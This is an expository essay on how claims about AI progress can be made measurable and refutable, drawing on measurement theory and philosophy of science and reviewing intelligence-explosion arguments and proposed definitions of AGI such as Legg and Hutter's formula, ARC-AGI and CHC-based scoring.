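# Can a measured curve refute claims about AI progress, and what does leaving general intelligence unmeasured cost?

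## What measuring a capability and refuting a claim involve

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are about how the abilities of AI systems change over time. People say that the systems are getting smarter, that improvement is speeding up, that it has stalled, or that AI will soon match human beings. They mostly have in mind *models*, which are trained AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired expert mathematicians to write. Many of the boldest claims concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means an AI about as able as people across most mental work, though definitions differ.

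Claims about AI progress usually come without numbers. Anyone who wants to check one against data has to choose a measurement to stand for the ability it describes, then say which result would show the claim to be false. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers worked on both problems long before there were AI models to test.

### Operational definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to develop new ways of measuring pressure before he could say what pressures he had reached. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) drew the general lesson that the operations used to measure a concept such as length fully define it.

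An *operational definition* defines a concept by stating how to measure it. On Bridgman's strict reading, a new procedure defines a new concept. We measure a playing field with a metre stick but infer the distance to a star from its light, so he counted these as two concepts of length. He thought they could share a name only if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied. Researchers who test weak models on easy questions and strong models on hard ones have the same worry, that the two tests may measure different capabilities.

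A school that wants to know how good its pupils are at mathematics could define mathematical ability as the mark on a certain two-hour exam. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in the same way in 1923, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called the definition narrow and offered it only as a starting point, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also regretted that they had chosen a word whose everyday meaning is much broader than what they measured.

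The school's declaration that its exam defines mathematical ability settles what the mark stands for, but it also rules out asking how well the exam measures that ability. By definition, the exam measures it perfectly, whatever is on the paper. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection to extreme versions of Bridgman's view, and Bridgman himself later conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" when read out of context. Parents and teachers mean more by "good at maths" than a mark on one paper, so they can reasonably ask whether the paper is a good test.

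### Construct validity

A *construct* is an attribute that we infer from performance because nobody can observe it directly, such as mathematical ability in a pupil or reasoning ability in a model. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to assess it.

Suppose a pupil gets a low mark on an exam, and a teacher watching the class at work sees that many of the errors come from misreading the questions. The exam is then partly a reading test, so the low mark doesn't mean what it seemed to mean. Coaching can also change what a mark means. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, say that a rise in scores after coaching doesn't count against a test if the pupils' schoolwork improves too, but that the test has poor validity if only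 the scores improve. A close counterpart in AI is *data contamination*, which happens when developers train a model on questions that a benchmark later uses to test it. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that the score may then reflect memorisation.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity reported as a degree, with numbers where possible, rather than as a verdict of "valid". Their worked example is a test of creativity, with creativity defined as something independent of knowledge. The test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, which gives a tentative lower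 bound of 36 per cent on creativity's share. The definition and the two further measurements therefore narrow that share only to a wide range, between 36 and 84 per cent.

How a term is defined matters as much as the data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second that a test works and the first that it does not. The same disagreement could arise over AGI, and it also arises over less ambitious terms. Branford and Kraft observe that a software engineer may want to know whether a model's mathematics is accurate enough for a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thought. Following work by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, they argue that a benchmark's designers should choose one meaning before they write the test.

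Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly fewer than half came with no reported argument or evidence for their validity. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. This goes further than the review does, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers haven't shown that it does. But some benchmarks have clear flaws. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, and in one set of airline-booking tasks an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent. Careful marking would not have helped because, as Caban notes, graders can agree perfectly about a score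 that measures the wrong thing.

People can measure something before they have a finished theory of it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People could already feel that some things were hotter than others, and they first trusted a column of mercury because it roughly agreed with what they felt. Then they found that different observers got the same reading from it, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. By the time physicists explained why mercury expands with heat, people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch.

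### Order, intervals and ratios

Even a test that measures the right thing may support fewer conclusions than its scores appear to. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

Finishing positions in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which records only order. The first runner may have won by a second or by a minute, and the labels 1, 5 and 90 would record the result as well as 1, 2 and 3. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals. He counted scales of intelligence as ordinal too, though he thought they were attempts to approximate something better.

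On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Gross, in *Measurement*, asks students whether a day at 20 °C is twice as warm as a day at 10 °C. It isn't, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is far less than twice 50.

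A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense on it. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it a day at 10°C and a day at 20°C measure about 283 and 293 kelvins, a difference of about 3.5 per cent. Lengths of time also form a ratio scale, but calendar dates form only an interval scale. A claim that a quantity doubles every year makes sense only if the quantity is measured on a ratio scale.

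Whether a scale is only ordinal matters for claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down. Three hypothetical models, released a year apart, might score 10, 20 and 30 on a benchmark. If the scale is only ordinal, any rescaling that keeps the scores in order is equally valid, including squaring them or taking their square roots.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
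|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Score squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 300 | 500 |
| Square root of score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but progress is steady on the original scores, accelerates on the squared scores and slows on the square roots. On an ordinal scale, there is no reason to prefer any of these. Order is enough to show that model C is better than model A, but showing that AI is improving faster than before requires equal units, and whether any score for AI capability has them is in dispute.

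Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, which Stevens's rules strictly didn't permit, but he granted that this often led to fruitful results. The averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Some statisticians have objected to the whole scheme, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They object to using Stevens's categories to dictate how people analyse data. The arithmetic in the table holds whether or not one accepts the categories.

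### What a claim forbids

After measuring a capability, we still have to say what would count against the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper met this problem in Vienna in 1919, while trying to work out why Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed so different in kind from the psychology of Freud and Alfred Adler. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) recalls describing to Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain anything a person did. According to the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who jumps in to save the child both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

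Einstein's theory of general relativity implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If photographs had shown no such shift, that would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better. In his view, a result supports a theory only if it could have turned out to contradict the theory. He compared vague predictions to those of soothsayers, who prophesy so loosely that they can hardly be wrong.

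"AI is making progress" is a prophecy of this sort. A believer can count a new record as progress, and can explain the lack of one by saying that the benchmark was too easy to register the improvement or that the improvement lay elsewhere. "AI has hit a wall" has the same problem, since a believer can dismiss every new record as a trick that works on one test. By contrast, the claim "the best score on this benchmark will reach 60 by the end of next year" can be refuted, because a best score of 59 on the last day of that year would contradict it.

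### Why a failed prediction does not name the culprit

A failed prediction does not by itself show that a hypothesis is false, although Popper wrote as though a missing shift in the starlight would simply have refuted Einstein. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this argument about physics earlier in the century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has observable consequences only together with *auxiliary assumptions*, which include beliefs about how the instruments work. If the hypothesis and the assumptions together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic does not settle which.

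Astronomers have faced this problem with both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, they kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and Einstein later provided a satisfactory explanation.

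Suppose the school with the maths exam brings in a new course, claims that it improves mathematical ability, and predicts higher marks, but the marks stay flat. The course may be useless. The exam may mostly test reading, so it could have missed an improvement in maths. Or something may have gone wrong on the day. Cronbach and Meehl list the same three possibilities for any failed prediction from a test: a wrong theory, a test that does not measure the construct, or a badly designed study. Blaming the exam every time would make the claim about the course irrefutable, so there have to be rules about when that is allowed.

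A claim about AI progress has the same structure. The word "progress" alone is too vague to refute. A few years of results can refute a curve that gives an expected score and a margin of error for each date, because the curve rules out every score outside the margin. But most people care less about the scores than about reasoning, research ability or general intelligence, and inferring any of these from the scores requires the auxiliary assumption that the test measures it. A curve can flatten because the benchmark has run out of hard questions while the models keep improving, or climb because the answers were in the models' training data. So whether results depart from a curve stated in advance or follow it for years, we still have to ask whether the curve measures what the claim is about.

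## Wording a claim about AI progress so that data could refute it

People make at least five kinds of claim about AI progress, and each requires something different of the measurement. "Model B is better than model A" ranks two models. "AGI by 2030" sets a threshold and a deadline. "Ability doubles every seven months" gives a rate, while "progress is accelerating" and "AI has hit a wall" describe the shape of a curve. "It isn't real intelligence" is an explanation that people can offer whatever the curve shows.

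| Kind of claim | Example | Scale it needs | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "Model B is better than model A at mathematics" | Ordinal | A solves clearly more problems than B on a fresh set |
| Threshold | "AGI by 2030" | Ordinal, with a pass mark | No model has reached the pass mark when the deadline arrives |
| Rate | "Ability doubles every seven months" | Ratio | The quantity less than triples in 14 months, when it should have quadrupled |
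| Shape | "Progress is accelerating" | Interval | Gains over successive years stay equal or shrink |
| Explanation | "It isn't real intelligence, only memory" | Depends on the prediction; order is often enough | Models do as well on newly written questions as on equally hard old ones |

Everyday wording often leaves the kind of claim unclear. "AI has hit a wall" could mean that models have stopped improving altogether. A single clearly better model would refute that, so an ordinal scale is enough to test it. More often people mean that improvement has slowed, and testing that requires comparing the sizes of gains. "By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and nobody can score "AGI by 2030" without a definition of AGI.

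Explanations need the most rewording before data could refute them. "It isn't real intelligence" is compatible with every possible score until the speaker names something that a really intelligent system would do and this one won't. A sceptic who thinks that models recite memorised answers can predict that they will do worse on newly written questions than on equally hard ones that have been online for years. If they do just as well, memorised answers don't explain the scores. The sceptic may still doubt that the models are intelligent, but will need another reason.

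### Acceleration depends on the units

Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating on this scale. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the number of doublings from 1 to that score, the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every gain is now 1, so progress is steady. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so if only the order of the scores is meaningful, no data could refute either "accelerating" or "steady".

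An interval scale removes the ambiguity because it permits fewer rescalings. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a score *x* may be rescaled only to *ax + b*, where *a* is positive, as when Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, so taking logarithms is not permitted. A permitted rescaling multiplies every gain by *a*, so a gain that was larger than the one before it stays larger.

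A percentage of problems solved is a count with a true zero, so a score that goes from 20 to 40 has doubled, but that doesn't necessarily mean mathematical ability has doubled. The scores are enough to support a claim that scores are accelerating, but someone who says ability is accelerating also has to argue that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability.

The choice of scale can change a study's findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, repeated its tests on more than one scale. Two findings had the same direction on every scale. A third held on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences in head-to-head comparisons, but not on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines benchmark scores.

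### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The century ended without one. A single miss can't strictly refute a forecast of "more probable than not", although a run of them would discredit the forecaster. Good gave no date for the explosion itself and no unit for measuring it.

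In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Suppose people build a first AI+, which exceeds them in intelligence by some amount. Because it is more intelligent, it is a better designer, so it can build a system that exceeds it by at least as much. That system can do the same, and after enough generations there is AI++.

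The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that it could fail if a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yielded only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the halving continued forever, every machine would still be better than its creator, but the total improvement would never reach 22 per cent. The ordinal claim that each machine can build a better one is therefore not enough to imply an explosion.

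The thesis compares proportions, so it assumes a ratio scale. In the earlier example, machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8. If each designs the next, the machine at 2 designs one at 4, and the machine at 4 designs one at 8, so doubling intelligence doubles design ability, as the thesis requires. On the logarithmic scale, the thesis fails for the same machines. Those at 2, 4 and 8 now score 1, 2 and 3. The machine at 1 designs one at 2, and the machine at 2 designs one at 3, so doubling intelligence multiplies design ability by only one and a half.

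Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. Intuition may settle some comparisons of large gaps, since most people would agree that a mouse is further from a human than one human is from another. But we can't judge by intuition whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another, and the thesis depends on such proportions.

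Chalmers also gives a version without general intelligence. It needs one capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that we care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. This version is an improvement because programming is easier to test than intelligence, but G must still be measured on a ratio scale, since Chalmers's formal statement requires that a system with twice as much G be able to create systems with at least twice as much G. He treats the link between G and H as an open question.

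Even with a good scale, his conclusion would be hard to refute. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, all "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He doesn't count everything that might stop an explosion as a defeater, since that would make the conclusion trivial. But if no explosion had happened by 2300, a defender could still look for a defeater to explain why.

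### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he disputes the claimed growth. He separates two meanings of "accelerating". A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 is accelerating in absolute terms, but its relative growth is constant at 100 per cent per step. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be too slow for an explosion. For example, something that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

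Most advocates have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth and reaches infinity on a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months intelligence is a thousand times its starting level, and at 18 months the curve goes to infinity. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, but the logarithm of a hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity at the same moment. Hyperbolic claims are therefore less sensitive to the choice of scale, but they are much harder to believe. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed.

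He expects growth in AI to slow for similar reasons. Good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also slow progress. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to almost nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics also limit growth.

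Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the thesis would hold over many generations of machines. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

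Thorstad's remaining argument also has a measurement problem. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But performance in chess and Go is measured by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially. One has since appeared, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, but as with Elo, it is unclear whether intelligence rises in proportion to it.

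Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what "intelligence" means in these arguments. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad says anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what sort of intelligence it describes, and why a machine with more of it should be proportionately better at designing machines.

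His objections to the Turing example and his demand for a definition hold on any scale. The objection from diminishing returns is weaker, because ideas get harder to find but AI systems could also supply more and more research effort, and it isn't clear which effect would win. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to discover. It also depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, because the process fizzles out if it can't.

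*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also words the claim more carefully than earlier work. Under its definition, an explosion occurs if the growth rate of a technology level *A* (the yearly change in *A* divided by *A*) keeps rising, by at least some fixed percentage for each 1 per cent rise in *A*. In the model this happens only if *r\**, the returns to research, is greater than 1. Each additional 1 per cent of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2 per cent if *r\** is 1.2, and lowers it by 0.2 per cent if *r\** is 0.8.

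Data could contradict that claim, provided somebody says how to measure *A*. It would take a long run of data, since *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations of self-improving systems don't imply sustained acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also allows for self-improvement that succeeds without an explosion, by only multiplying the speed of progress. If the speed of progress tripled and then held steady, that would be important, but it would count against an explosion.

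### Predictions that could easily have failed

A claim can be refutable and still risk very little. Paul Meehl thought that a theory earns credit by passing tests it could easily have failed. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) illustrates this with an imaginary theory of climate. If the theory predicts rain sometime next April, and it rains, nobody is impressed. Correctly predicting more rain in April than in May is hardly better. A correct forecast of rain on exactly seven days in April might get some attention, but it could be luck. Correctly naming the seven days is far more impressive, because there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. If the theory also gets the inches of rain on each day roughly right, people will start to think it must have a lot of merit.

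Psychologists mostly predicted only which of two groups would score higher, as in "more in April than in May." Even a worthless theory has about an even chance of being right about that. Meehl (1967) noticed that better instruments make such predictions easier to confirm, because those instruments can detect even a trivial difference. In physics, better instruments make theories harder to confirm, because physicists predict numbers.

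"Scores will rise" is weaker still. The best score on record can't go down, so the prediction can fail only if no model beats the record. "The best score will be between 60 and 64 on 31 December 2027" is stronger because a best score below 60 or above 64 on that date would refute it.

A precise prediction can still be a safe one. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen by ten points a year for three years and now stands at 40. Extending the trend gives about 50 next year, so a new theory that also predicts 50 gains little support when the score comes in at 51. A prediction of 65 would test the theory, because people who didn't share it would expect a different score. A sceptic who predicted 42 would be taking a similar risk.

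Meehl's research shows how a theory can produce such a number. He suspected that a dominant gene underlies schizophrenia, so he expected half the parents of people with the illness to carry it. If a psychological test detects a share *p* of carriers and wrongly flags a share *q* of non-carriers, then a share *½p + ½q* of the parents should test positive. With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, the theory predicts 45 per cent. He admitted that if the result was different, he could always blame the test or the diagnoses. Doing so after the fact would go against the spirit of the rules, because a fair researcher says beforehand what would count as a strong reason to reject the theory.

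### A checklist, and two slogans rewritten

Seven details turn a vague claim about AI progress into a prediction that data could refute. Whoever makes the claim should write them down before the results come in.

- **Quantity:** what the number counts, and whether its scale supports the claim.
- **Task population:** which tasks the claim covers, and how the testers choose a sample of them.
- **Eligible models:** whether unreleased models count, and how much computing power, human help and money each model may use.
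- **Date:** the day of the measurement, including the starting point for any claim about change.
- **Margin:** how far the result may stray before it counts as a miss.
- **Refuting result:** the outcome that would make the speaker give up the claim, along with any checks that the test itself must pass first.
- **Judge:** who runs the test and decides borderline cases.

An optimist who says "AI is improving exponentially" could make the claim testable by saying "The length of software task that the best publicly available model completes half the time will at least triple between 1 January 2027 and 1 March 2028, and at least triple again by 1 May 2029." Task length here is the time a human expert needs, which has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. Each period lasts 14 months. Doubling every seven months would quadruple the length in each period, so requiring only a tripling leaves a margin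 for error. Linear growth would fail the test, because a quantity that gains the same amount in both periods less than doubles in the second.

An outside evaluator would judge the claim using a fixed set of tasks and a spending limit per task. Some of the tasks would have to be more than sixteen times as long as current models can manage, or the best models could exceed what the test can measure before the second period ends. If the task length that models can manage less than triples in either period, the optimist loses. If it triples in both, the optimist has good evidence about software tasks, but the slogan made a much broader claim.

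A sceptic who says "AI has hit a wall" could make the claim testable by predicting that, on a set of 500 unpublished mathematics problems, the best publicly available model on 31 December 2027 will score less than ten percentage points higher than the best one on 1 January 2027. A judge keeps the problems secret, draws them at random from a larger pool, and gives every model the same budget. The problems should be hard enough that the best model at the start solves about 40 per cent, which leaves ample room to improve. A gain of ten points or more would refute the claim, and luck is unlikely to produce one, because the sampling error on a score near 40 per cent is about two points. Mathematics scores have been climbing quickly, so the sceptic would be taking a large risk and would deserve considerable credit if the prediction came true.

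## Choosing a definition of general intelligence that can be scored

"AGI by 2030" fails the first item on that checklist because nobody can measure AGI until someone decides what to count. Most proposals for what to count belong to one of four families.

| Family | What the score counts | How testers would get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Reward across all environments, or efficiency at learning new skills | A weighted sum, or unfamiliar puzzles and games | The cost of computing, or whatever puzzles and games don't test |
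| Economic | Jobs that machines can do | Trying machines out on a list of jobs | Abilities that no employer pays for |
| Psychometric | Mental abilities that psychologists have found in people | Adapted human tests, averaged | Physical skills and professional know-how |
| Staged or profiled | The share of people a system outperforms | The same tests for people and systems | Differences between systems that beat everyone in the comparison group |

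### Reward across every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper from 2007. They summed up many informal definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote a formula for it:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent, *π*, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment, *μ*, is a world, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward in it never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in *μ*, and Σ sums the results over all environments.

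Each reward is weighted before the rewards are added up. The weight depends on *K*(*μ*), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate the score, a preference Legg and Hutter defend by appeal to Occam's razor.

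Suppose there were only two environments, a maze with a 2-bit program and a card game with a 6-bit program. An agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game scores about 0.23, while an agent with those two results swapped scores about 0.06.

Nobody can calculate the full score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out *K* for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter one, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness instead estimated the score by testing simple agents on random samples of programs.

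The choice of programming language, or "reference machine", is a worse problem. In a different language the maze might need 6 bits and the card game 2, which would reverse the two agents' ranking. Switching from one language to another changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but 20 bits are enough to multiply a weight by a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, even one that looks stupid, some choice of language brings its score close to the maximum. The theory gives no reason to prefer one language over another.

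The formula also ignores computing time, so an agent that needs a million years per move can score as well as one that moves instantly. And it doesn't specify which score counts as human level, so it can't be used to settle "AGI by 2030". It does make the weights explicit, though. Anyone designing a practical test of general ability also has to decide how much each task counts, and often does so without defending the choice.

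### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and how much experience it has had.

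He also designed a test, ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts a system as an AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, with no more effort than they need.

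ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. A system that takes more actions than the baseline is less efficient, because it needed more experience of the game.

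When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored 0.26 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. Part of that rise came from a change in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Another harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other, both at maximum effort.

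OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 81.2 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The rise since March is very large with either harness, but a forecast about ARC-AGI-3 has to specify the harness, and the ranking of models can depend on it.

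With the more helpful harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It reported that this expectation had failed, which it could determine only because it had a human baseline.

The result also depends on counting actions. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Measured in money, people would almost certainly still be ahead. The count also covers only experience within the game, not what a model learned in training or what a person learned in life.

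ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that a fourth version of the test, about inventing new ideas, should follow in early 2027. A low score on such a test can count against the claim that AGI has arrived, but a high score can't establish it. That is a reasonable way to use a test, but someone who waits for the next version whenever a model passes will never have to admit that AGI has arrived.

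### Paid work

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a more practical test, the "employment test", which measures progress as the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Employers already know how to judge whether someone does a job acceptably, and a fraction of jobs has a true zero. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a version of this idea, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

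To score either version, someone has to decide which jobs to list. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2 per cent did in 2000, largely because machines had taken over the work. Tractors and combine harvesters would score highly on a list of jobs from 1900, but if the list drops each job once machines have taken it over, the score might never rise. Nilsson would not have counted the tractor as intelligent, since he wanted general-purpose systems that could learn thousands of jobs. However, the fraction alone doesn't distinguish one such system from thousands of specialised machines.

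"Most work" could also mean most occupations, most workers or most wages. A system that can do three quarters of occupations passes on the first reading, but fails on the second if those occupations employ only a fifth of the workforce. The score also depends on whether it counts jobs that machines could do or jobs they have taken over, since prices, laws and customers also affect which jobs they take over.

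OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which is easier to count, but this definition matters mostly for contracts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

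### Tests designed for people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They choose which abilities to count using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each 10 points.

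| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

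The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which the testers check by asking the model, for example, to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for retrieving facts without making any up. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has replaced it several times since, so its total of 57 per cent does not show how the best models of late 2026 would score.

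Anyone can score a model with the framework, because it specifies tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions. Evaluators can therefore switch to better tests as these appear, and developers can't simply train on the answers. But two evaluators can give the same model different total scores, so anyone who uses the score in a forecast has to say whose scoring will count.

The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51 per cent. If speed were left out instead, the score would rise to 60 per cent.

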